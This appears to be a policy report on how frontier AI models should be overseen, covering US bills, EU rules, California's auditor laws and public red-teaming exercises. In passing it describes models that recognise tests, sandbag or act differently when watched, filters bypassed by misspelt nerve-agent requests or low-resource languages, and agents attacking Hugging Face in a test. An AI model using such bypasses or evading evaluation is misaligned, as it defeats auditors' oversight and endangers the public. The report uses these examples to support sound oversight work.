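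The number of state AI bills gives technology companies a serious reason to want a single set of national rules. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 such bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That claim is much weaker, because most of the sum is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow.

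Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three, partly because it deals with the speed of AI development. Under the draft, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require human oversight of research, which would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI development. The draft would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. It is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said that the companies should show they have done their homework before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

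### What Europe already requires

The European Union has had a binding law since 2024. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any risks this reveals. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act.

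Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate each model, in addition to testing it themselves. The Act does not require this outside testing. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched properly for evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

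The Act binds every developer that puts such a model on the European market, but the Code is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this by other means. So a developer can legally sell a frontier model in Europe without outside testing if it can persuade officials that its own evaluation was adequate.

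The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its powers to do so date only from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, equal to 900 days of FRONTIER's ordinary fine for one violation. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

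The law has at least changed what companies write down. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier safety law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus does not extend to who may halt a model. The European rules also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, so they do less to constrain a model still in testing.

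### Whether officials know enough

The most practical objection is that government lacks the skill to judge frontier models. CAISI is short of money and talent and has recently lost staff, including the researcher Paul Christiano, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale. Their July bill instead gave nearly all its duties to a new under secretary, without the money or hiring powers. Even the earlier sum would have been at most 3% of what a single company in the bill's top tier spends on AI development over the same period.

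OpenAI replies that government has knowledge no company can match, because it holds classified intelligence and employs scientists who understand chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a chatbot produces a recipe for a nerve agent, a government chemist may be the only person who can judge whether it would work and lawfully tell the developer. OpenAI proposes that government recruit more experts through faster hiring, better pay and temporary postings from industry.

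A deeper version of the objection is that nobody yet knows enough to test the models properly. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* rejected simply funding CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". It favours licensing private verifiers, arguing that this would attract investment to the missing science. But private verifiers have no adequate tests to run either. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors.

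A regulator can have the authority to act on a flaw without having the expertise to find it. Judges rule on surgery and bridge design without practising either, because the parties bring them expert evidence. Similarly, a Commerce Secretary could halt a model based on an IVO's report. The Secretary would still need advisers good enough to spot a bad report, but that takes a much smaller staff than testing every model from scratch.

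### Eighteen months

Congress has been slow. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page first draft in June. It would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act then went to another committee as a separate bill. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

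Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could again chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed federal standards, testing by both government and independent experts, and audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. If he vetoed a bill, an override would require two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need to win over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

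Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so a bill that passed in January 2027 would not take full effect until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary, however, could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the evaluators inside companies are among the delayed measures, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model during those 18 months but would have to rely on others to find it. Sending in evaluators first and writing the detailed standards later would make more sense.

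Slow legislation is a stronger reason to give a regulator broad powers and let it update the details, as the EU did with its Code, than to leave the decision with the companies. The July letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented a bill as a direct response to the letter. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can improve themselves. Such monitoring could begin while Congress debated other rules.

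### When a government stops the wrong model

The executive branch can act much faster than Congress, as it did in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

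The episode proves that a government can stop a frontier model and shows why people fear that power. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). While the criteria are secret, outsiders have no good way to tell a justified halt from a favour to a rival or punishment for a company that annoyed the president. By Bovens's definition the developers were answering to the government, but it is hard to name a forum that could make the government explain itself.

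Supporters of legislation can reply that this discretion already exists and that a statute would limit it. The July FRONTIER Act would have required each emergency order to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and would have required the Secretary to send the order to Congress. The bill also made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent one form of abuse, but an administration could still give a different reason, such as foreign access to American technology, and use export controls as before.

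Time limits would help less than they appear to. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, well within the 45 days that FRONTIER would have allowed on a preliminary determination. In an industry where a few weeks' lead is valuable, a malicious order could harm a company before a judge ruled on it. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, an official who wanted to hurt a company could also do so by delaying approval of its model. A deadline for decisions and a duty to publish reasons would reduce that danger. OpenAI's proposal to let developers launch when the evaluator is late would remove it, but would let them release models before anyone had finished checking them.

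All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at any time. That keeps the regulator answerable to voters but also exposes it to a president's grudges and friendships. An agency whose leaders had fixed terms would be better protected from both, but voters would find it harder to correct if it became too close to the industry.

A president who prefers to let companies police themselves could also leave the power unused. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, judged the federal executive too capricious to rely on and put more hope in the states. California is considering its own shutdown powers. The three federal bills would let stronger state laws stand, so a state might still be able to act if the Commerce Secretary ignored a danger. However, more officials would then be able to stop a model for bad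 reasons.

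## The case for independent evaluators and licensed auditors

When a model's safety is disputed, the developer has a financial interest in one answer, and a government may have political reasons to prefer another. Supporters of independent evaluators want the evidence to come from people with no stake in the result. They point to failures of self-assessment in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which regulators had let Boeing certify much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

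Publishing more information would not remove the need for an outside expert. Some details, such as exactly how a filter recognises a request for a chemical weapon, have to stay secret because attackers could use them to get past the filter. Much of the rest means little to a lay reader. Companies already let financial auditors read confidential accounts, and investors rely on the auditors' published conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI safety.

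Proponents of private auditors prefer them to officials partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts, and partly because spreading the work among several organisations keeps any one institution from controlling AI oversight. The second reason is more persuasive since June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. If an outside auditor had published a conclusion about those models, people could at least have compared it with the government's decision.

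Audits might also ease the prisoner's dilemma among developers. At present, a careless company can describe its safety work in the same words as a careful one while spending less on it. If customers and insurers trusted auditors' conclusions, a company that spent three extra months on tests would have credible evidence of that work. But this would only work if most developers took part. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only responsible companies pay for audits, they may fall behind their competitors while the public remains exposed to the risks from the others.

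### What an auditor would examine

The frontier AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would depend on deep and secure access to a developer's non-public information. They would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights
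- social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

California's existing frontier safety law, SB 53, leaves out the last of these.

The auditor would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can give a misleading picture of the company. A developer has many versions of its models, and the public one may be the best behaved. Its engineers may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a request in a chat window may carry out the same task in small steps when it runs as an agent. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights poorly secured. An auditor who looked only at products on sale would have missed the danger in the test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

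Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computer use can reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned, and interviews with staff can reveal that employees routinely ignore a written release procedure. An audit's conclusions would also expire when the model or its safeguards changed materially, though the field has yet to agree on what counts as a material change.

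### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish thorough audits from brief ones. The level describes how much confidence the audit's findings warrant, so a company could get a damning report at any level.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
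|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of one system and switch some safeguards off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026 |
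| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

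Suppose the developer of the chatbot that answers misspelt nerve-agent requests says its filter works. AAL-1 auditors might discover the misspelling trick in three weeks of attacks, but they would have to rely on the company to tell them which filter its customers get. At AAL-2, they would check that the system they tested is the one on sale, rerun some of the company's own tests and find out who approved the release. AAL-3 auditors could also find an unfiltered copy that staff were using internally. AAL-4 is for a company trying hard to hide that copy. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify safety agreements between the United States and China.

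They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Their dates for the two highest levels depended on significant investment starting soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

The cost of an audit is a small obstacle for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends $1 million on AI development in less than three hours. The risk of leaks is a greater obstacle, because each higher level gives auditors more access to the company.

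The White House Accord sets no level of assurance, so three weeks of outside testing would satisfy it just as well as six months with access to a company's records.

### An auditor of auditors

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals. It would write auditing standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The government would have the final say on the standards, which would give the body legitimacy, but the body would sit outside the civil service so that it could change its methods quickly.

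This would give auditors a forum in Bovens's sense. However, the board would need inspectors who can tell a good audit from a bad one, and those inspectors would come from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private organisations a larger role than auditing. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails to achieve those outcomes.

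A government might, for instance, ban public models from giving usable help with chemical weapons. One private regulator could require its clients to remove certain chemistry papers from the training data, while another could insist on filters and close monitoring of suspicious accounts. Officials would not have to write a detailed test, so they would be less likely to write one into law that becomes obsolete.

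The danger is that regulators would compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud, because officials can count the cases, but much harder for rare disasters. If a lax regulator's clients had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's clients had a 0.5% chance, the lax regulator would still have a 77% chance of a clean record after five years, against about 98% for the strict one. To tell them apart before a catastrophe, officials would have to examine the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to save them from needing.

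California considered something similar. Under earlier drafts of a bill that CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have set requirements, certified the models that met them and decertified any that no longer did. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. A later draft, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and stricter "advanced safety" ones. The legislature dropped both ideas before it passed the bill. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source.

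### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed both, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets them apply for the higher status of IVO.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 would presumably have to register, but a red team that attacks a chatbot only for the developer's information probably would not. To register, an auditor tells the state which standards it applies and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

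Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), auditors may accept reasonable payment from the company they audit, but may not have any other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and may not audit their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets an auditor join the company as soon as the work is over.

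Each audit must end in a signed report that contains:

- the audit's scope and objectives
- the results and the evidence for them
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company has followed its own safety standards
- anything the auditor could not assess, including gaps in access.

The auditor gives this report to the audited company and keeps the records for at least ten years. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. A developer that learned of the nerve-agent flaw from its auditor could therefore keep the finding private, unless another law required it to report the problem.

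Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must consider factors including technical expertise, independence and how an applicant handles conflicts of interest when it designates an IVO. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may charge the company market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity, under procedures it has not yet written. IVOs must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods and funding, but the law does not require them to include their findings about any company.

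Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, and *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) expressly states that it creates no such requirement. Companies may still want an audit to reassure customers or to use as evidence if they are sued. But so far, California has regulated auditors without ensuring demand for audits.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

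| | Date in the statute | Date in the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application procedures for IVOs | By 1 January 2028 | By 1 May 2027 |
| Public registry of auditors | By 1 January 2029 | By 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors doing audits that the law covers | From 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order sets 1 December 2027 as the date for the registry, though a legal summary on Mondaq also gives 1 May. If the agency meets the December date, registration will be voluntary for the first 13 months. The registry could be expensive to run. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft.

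The order also told the agency to advise the governor by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures. One would make large frontier developers admit IVOs to their labs for periodic audits. Another would require independent verification of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must already file. Either would compel developers to undergo independent checks, which the two laws do not. In September, Ya Libnan reported that an Illinois bill would require a yearly outside report on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and that a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of the models every four months.

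### Too few auditors

All six companies in the White House Accord are supposed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and they will be looking for many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 only a few evaluators had early or privileged access to frontier models, while most had the same access as any customer. Many of the best-qualified experts own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest these experts could help with an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but should not lead it.

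The shortage is less serious than it sounds because there are few frontier developers. One AAL-2 audit for each of the six signatories might need only a few dozen specialists, though that is a guess. A lead auditor could take responsibility for the conclusions and hire outside biologists, security testers and corporate governance specialists for parts of the work. Security testers can already be hired from a well-established industry.

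AB 1405 offers another source of staff by treating licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and reports. Accounting firms know how to collect evidence and interview employees. They are much less likely to know how to test whether a chatbot can be made to give instructions for producing a nerve agent, and would need partners who do.

A shortage of auditors is a good reason to introduce compulsory audits in stages, beginning with the largest developers and AAL-1 or AAL-2. But it doesn't justify waiting for the sector to grow first, because few people will train as auditors if no company has to pay for audits. The shortage is a bigger obstacle to AAL-3, which would keep several teams at each company for years. If every state demanded its own audits as well, there would soon be too few experts to do them.

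### Tests that a model may recognise

A more fundamental objection is that auditors would rely on poor tests. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede much of this. Benchmarks may contain errors, or questions that the model saw during training, and may not measure what their names suggest. Companies and evaluators seldom publish a substantive account of the threats they are testing for, and nobody has yet written criteria for a frontier audit that are both detailed enough and generally accepted.

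Tests reveal less about a model that can recognise them. If 40,000 random requests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.0075%, but only if the model treats the test like ordinary use. If it recognises 90% of the requests as tests and behaves perfectly on those, only the other 4,000 give any information, and the limit rises tenfold to 0.075%, or 750,000 failures per billion requests. If it recognises every request as a test, a clean result is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, however many requests the auditor sends.

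Auditors who can study a model's internal workings may find signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and those with access to logs can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to train on an auditor's questions. These measures help only partly, and a capable enough model might defeat them.

Independent evaluators have the same testing methods as companies and governments, so the weakness of those methods is no reason to leave the work to either. Much of an audit also concerns what the company did, which an auditor can check without predicting what a model will do. Such checks would have been useful in the six early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, where outsiders often could not tell whether the repairs had worked. But an auditor still can't promise that the model is safe, and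 the public could misunderstand this, just as it has long tended to think a clean financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud.

BSA, a software trade group, argued against SB 813 on related grounds, warning that the state would favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field had matured. The final law reduces that risk by letting each IVO propose its own methods and requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. Waiting for the field to mature is also risky. The United States required approval for new drugs only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

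### Private judges of public risk

Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that already evaluate AI or could gain business from compulsory audits, including METR and Apollo Research. If such organisations decided which models were safe enough to release, they would be deciding how much risk the public should accept, which is a public power nobody elected them to exercise.

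The seriousness of this objection depends on what happens after the auditor reaches a conclusion. California's laws don't require anyone to act on it, so an IVO has influence but no power over a release. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, an IVO would test the model, but a government regulator would decide whether to approve it. The objection is much stronger against the first version of SB 813, in which private bodies would have written the requirements and judged whether a model met them. Brundage and colleagues avoid most of it by proposing that governments set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent or misleading audits.

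Even then, the technical finding is difficult to separate from the political decision. If a chatbot gives four of the six steps for making a nerve agent, an auditor has to decide whether that is "usable help", and the answer depends partly on how much risk other people should bear. The vaguer the law, the more of that decision passes to the auditor. The July FRONTIER Act would have left IVOs to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, a highly political question for a private company to decide. A legislature can keep more of the decision by defining the unacceptable outcome precisely and requiring officials to approve the thresholds that auditors use.

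Officials would also need to know when auditors make mistakes. AB 1405 lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state and protects the auditor's employees who do so. Employees are far more likely to have something to report, because the law gives the public no right to read the audit.

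## The case for giving the public a direct role

Officials and auditors act on the public's behalf, but they can overlook a harm that has never happened to people like them. Supporters of a direct public role want the people AI may harm to help decide what counts as harm. They argue that this is fairer because an election gives someone little chance to object to a particular chatbot. They also argue that people who live with a problem notice signs of it that a company's chosen experts miss.

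Members of the public could take part in tests, see the results of tests that others run, or have a say over whether a company builds a system. Most experiments with public participation so far have involved testing.

### What affected people notice

Many South Koreans look down on people who attended universities outside the Seoul area. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of such universities to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this prejudice. After 20 minutes of training, each participant had 45 minutes to try. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

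Many participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to imagine a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university, then belittling that tutor in a phone call to a friend. A software engineer in California would be unlikely to think of that scene.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't prove that these participants found more than other testers would have. Kim and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier research, in which people rated the same conversation as more harmful if it stereotyped their own group. A company whose testers all come from outside a stereotyped group will therefore tend to record less harm than members of that group would.

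Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not reveal a stranger's social security number, but it is harder to agree on what is fair. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, trace the pictures to a hidden step that added terms for diversity to users' requests, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not all show white men. People disagreed about how the model should have behaved, and expertise in machine learning could not settle the argument.

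Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, point out that somebody has to choose what a red team looks for, who belongs to it and what counts as a successful attack. They want democratic input into at least some of those choices. Advocates for poorly served patients, for instance, would look for different faults in a medical chatbot than a rival company's engineers. A chatbot can also appear free of discrimination because nobody told the testers to look for it.

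The public has less to add to the standard for chemical weapons, because nearly everyone agrees on it, but could still help with testing. Ordinary users often misspell words, and one who noticed that misspelt requests on a milder subject got past the filter would have found the same flaw that affects requests about nerve agents.

### Two large public tests

In August 2023, 2,244 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attacked eight language models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The chatbots were fairly hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into mistakes. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that 76% of submitted attempts to get faulty mathematics succeeded, as did 61% of those for false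 geography and 45% of those for false legal information.

The most successful methods looked much like ordinary use. Participants asked for a story, or spoke with authority about a topic until the model agreed with something false. The organisers' summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concludes that innocent users may do the same by accident. This is a good reason to include amateurs in tests, since a professional attacker may not think to behave like a trusting customer.

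But the organisers released the conversations without saying which company's model had produced each one. The models also weren't comparable, because some had little safety training while others had extra filters. The exercise taught people that chatbots make mistakes, but nobody could use the published data to question a particular developer about its model's mistakes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a more controlled approach in September and October 2024, when it piloted its programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped organise the 2023 event, ran the public part online. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. The whole pilot covered seven applications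 from five organisations, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

The red-teamers worked on three harmless tasks, each a stand-in for a more serious danger. NIST also tested the applications with a short fixed list of prompts and had other people use the applications normally. Each row of the table gives example scores for a different application on one task, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk, so scores are comparable only within a row.

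| What red-teamers tried to get | Danger it stood in for | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot spoilers for a TV series | Leaks of private or dangerous information | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Recipes that break the user's dietary rules | Harmful bias and other risks of personalisation | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| False travel information | Confident falsehoods | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |

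Red-teamers exposed more risk than the fixed prompts in two of the three examples. The meal planner did worst on its fixed list of eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The TV application did worst with ordinary users, who weren't trying to break anything. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that public red-teaming works better alongside other tests than in place of them.

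Judging the answers was also difficult. Across all three kinds of test, NIST (2025) counted 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules. Annotators answered yes in 185 and no in 445, and couldn't tell in the other 111 (15%). In a calibrated set of 267 judgements, they found violations in 18%.

The harmless tasks made it safe to invite anyone, but they limited what the exercise could reveal about severe dangers. Developers work hard to train models to refuse requests about chemical weapons and have little reason to do the same for television plots, so a model that gives away an ending may still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

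### What happened to the findings

NIST published its pilot report in November 2025, about a year after the tests. The programme is meant to inform later standards, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, and does not certify products. The example scores identify the applications only as A, B and C, so they put no pressure on any company.

Political pressure reportedly kept the results of a follow-up exercise unpublished. In October 2024 red-teamers chosen from the 30 highest scorers met at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, to attack products that four organisations had volunteered, including Meta's Llama model. In two days they found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for example, gave information about joining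 terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

The organisers finished a report, but it was never published, as a participant confirmed in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. Company representatives had attended the exercise, so the developers could learn about the flaws immediately, while the public had to wait ten months until *Wired* described them.

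A government that sponsors a public test can withhold the results. An agreement to publish on a fixed date, signed before the test begins, would make that harder.

Singapore made more use of its exercise. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator worked with Humane Intelligence to test models for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, who include people from both organisations, say the exercise produced data for new benchmarks and found problems that the Singaporean government is pursuing.

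### Who sets the agenda, and who does the work

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for a report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They found that organisers usually invite the public to evaluate systems that companies have already built, which the researchers call a power asymmetry. A user can show that a chatbot insults people from her town, but she has no influence over its data, its purpose or the decision to launch it.

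The instructions that public testers receive matter almost as much as inviting them. The 2023 event gave participants 21 categories of harm, which helped the organisers cover known problems. But one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers given a list tend to rely on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look elsewhere. Open instructions leave more room for testers to find unexpected failures. At an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, a participant asked a model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. The model couldn't answer, a failure that a company's list of harms would be unlikely to include.

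Some specialists think such events undervalue skill. One of those interviewed complained that companies were using people picked "off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. This objection is strong when testers must judge whether a chemical recipe would work, but much weaker when they must judge whether an answer demeans someone, because the person it describes has relevant expertise. Skill can also be taught. Most of the Korean participants struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success. A participant in Greenwood, who compared the event to feeding caviar to a baby, wanted organisers to introduce beginners more gradually.

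Companies also get much of this work free. When people post a trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can use it to fix the product. Fast Company Middle East's *We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws* argues that developers should pay for this work, with the largest firms covering most of the cost. It suggests funding government-sponsored tests through a tax on revenue from AI products, at a rate that rises with the size of the firm.

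Payment solves only part of the problem. Some of Anthropic's paid crowdworkers filled in one template again and again, asking for an insult for group X that began with letter Y, because they earned more by working fast. Hourly pay would remove that incentive, but not the strain of the work. The Korean participants received $38 for sessions of 120 to 150 minutes. Their distress rose sharply, their regard for their own group fell, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though the researchers had provided a meditation break and excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Many participants felt empowered by the work, and 14 wanted more time. Organisers can reasonably ask people to do this work, but they should not treat it as a cheap substitute for professional testing.

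Participation does not guarantee influence either. Developers rarely told the hired testers in Singh and colleagues' study what they had changed because of the tests. A student at the 2023 event worried that companies were harvesting participants' data while appearing to listen. If developers don't have to respond to the findings of a public test, the test does not provide accountability in Bovens's sense. Requiring them to respond in writing to each serious finding by a deadline would be a modest start.

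### A right to know, and protection for those who look

Fast Company Middle East's article concludes that companies should have to reveal flaws because nobody can opt out of the risks. It accepts secrecy before a product's release but would afterwards ban the non-disclosure agreements that OpenAI required of its paid network of testers. Such agreements can also keep information from the developer. Singh and colleagues found that testers often avoided discussing a safety problem with the company that had hired them so they could write about it later.

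Outside researchers who test an AI model without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit if they break the company's terms of service. US law does not specifically protect good-faith testing of AI models. In 2024 the researcher Shayne Longpre and others called for a legal "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical one that would stop companies from suspending their accounts. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported stronger protections of both kinds, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

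Developers have some reason to hesitate over a safe harbour, because a researcher who spends a week trying to extract weapons instructions looks much like a criminal doing the same. The safe harbour could require people to register in advance and report what they find promptly, which few criminals would do. But if the developer alone decided who qualified, it could exclude its critics.

Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. In software security, they normally tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI had no such routine. He said it was often unclear whom to tell, since a flaw in one model can affect every company that builds products on it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which would add fuller documentation of each model, automated checks of reported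 flaws and a process for resolving disputes. Its scope would expand as people found new uses for AI.

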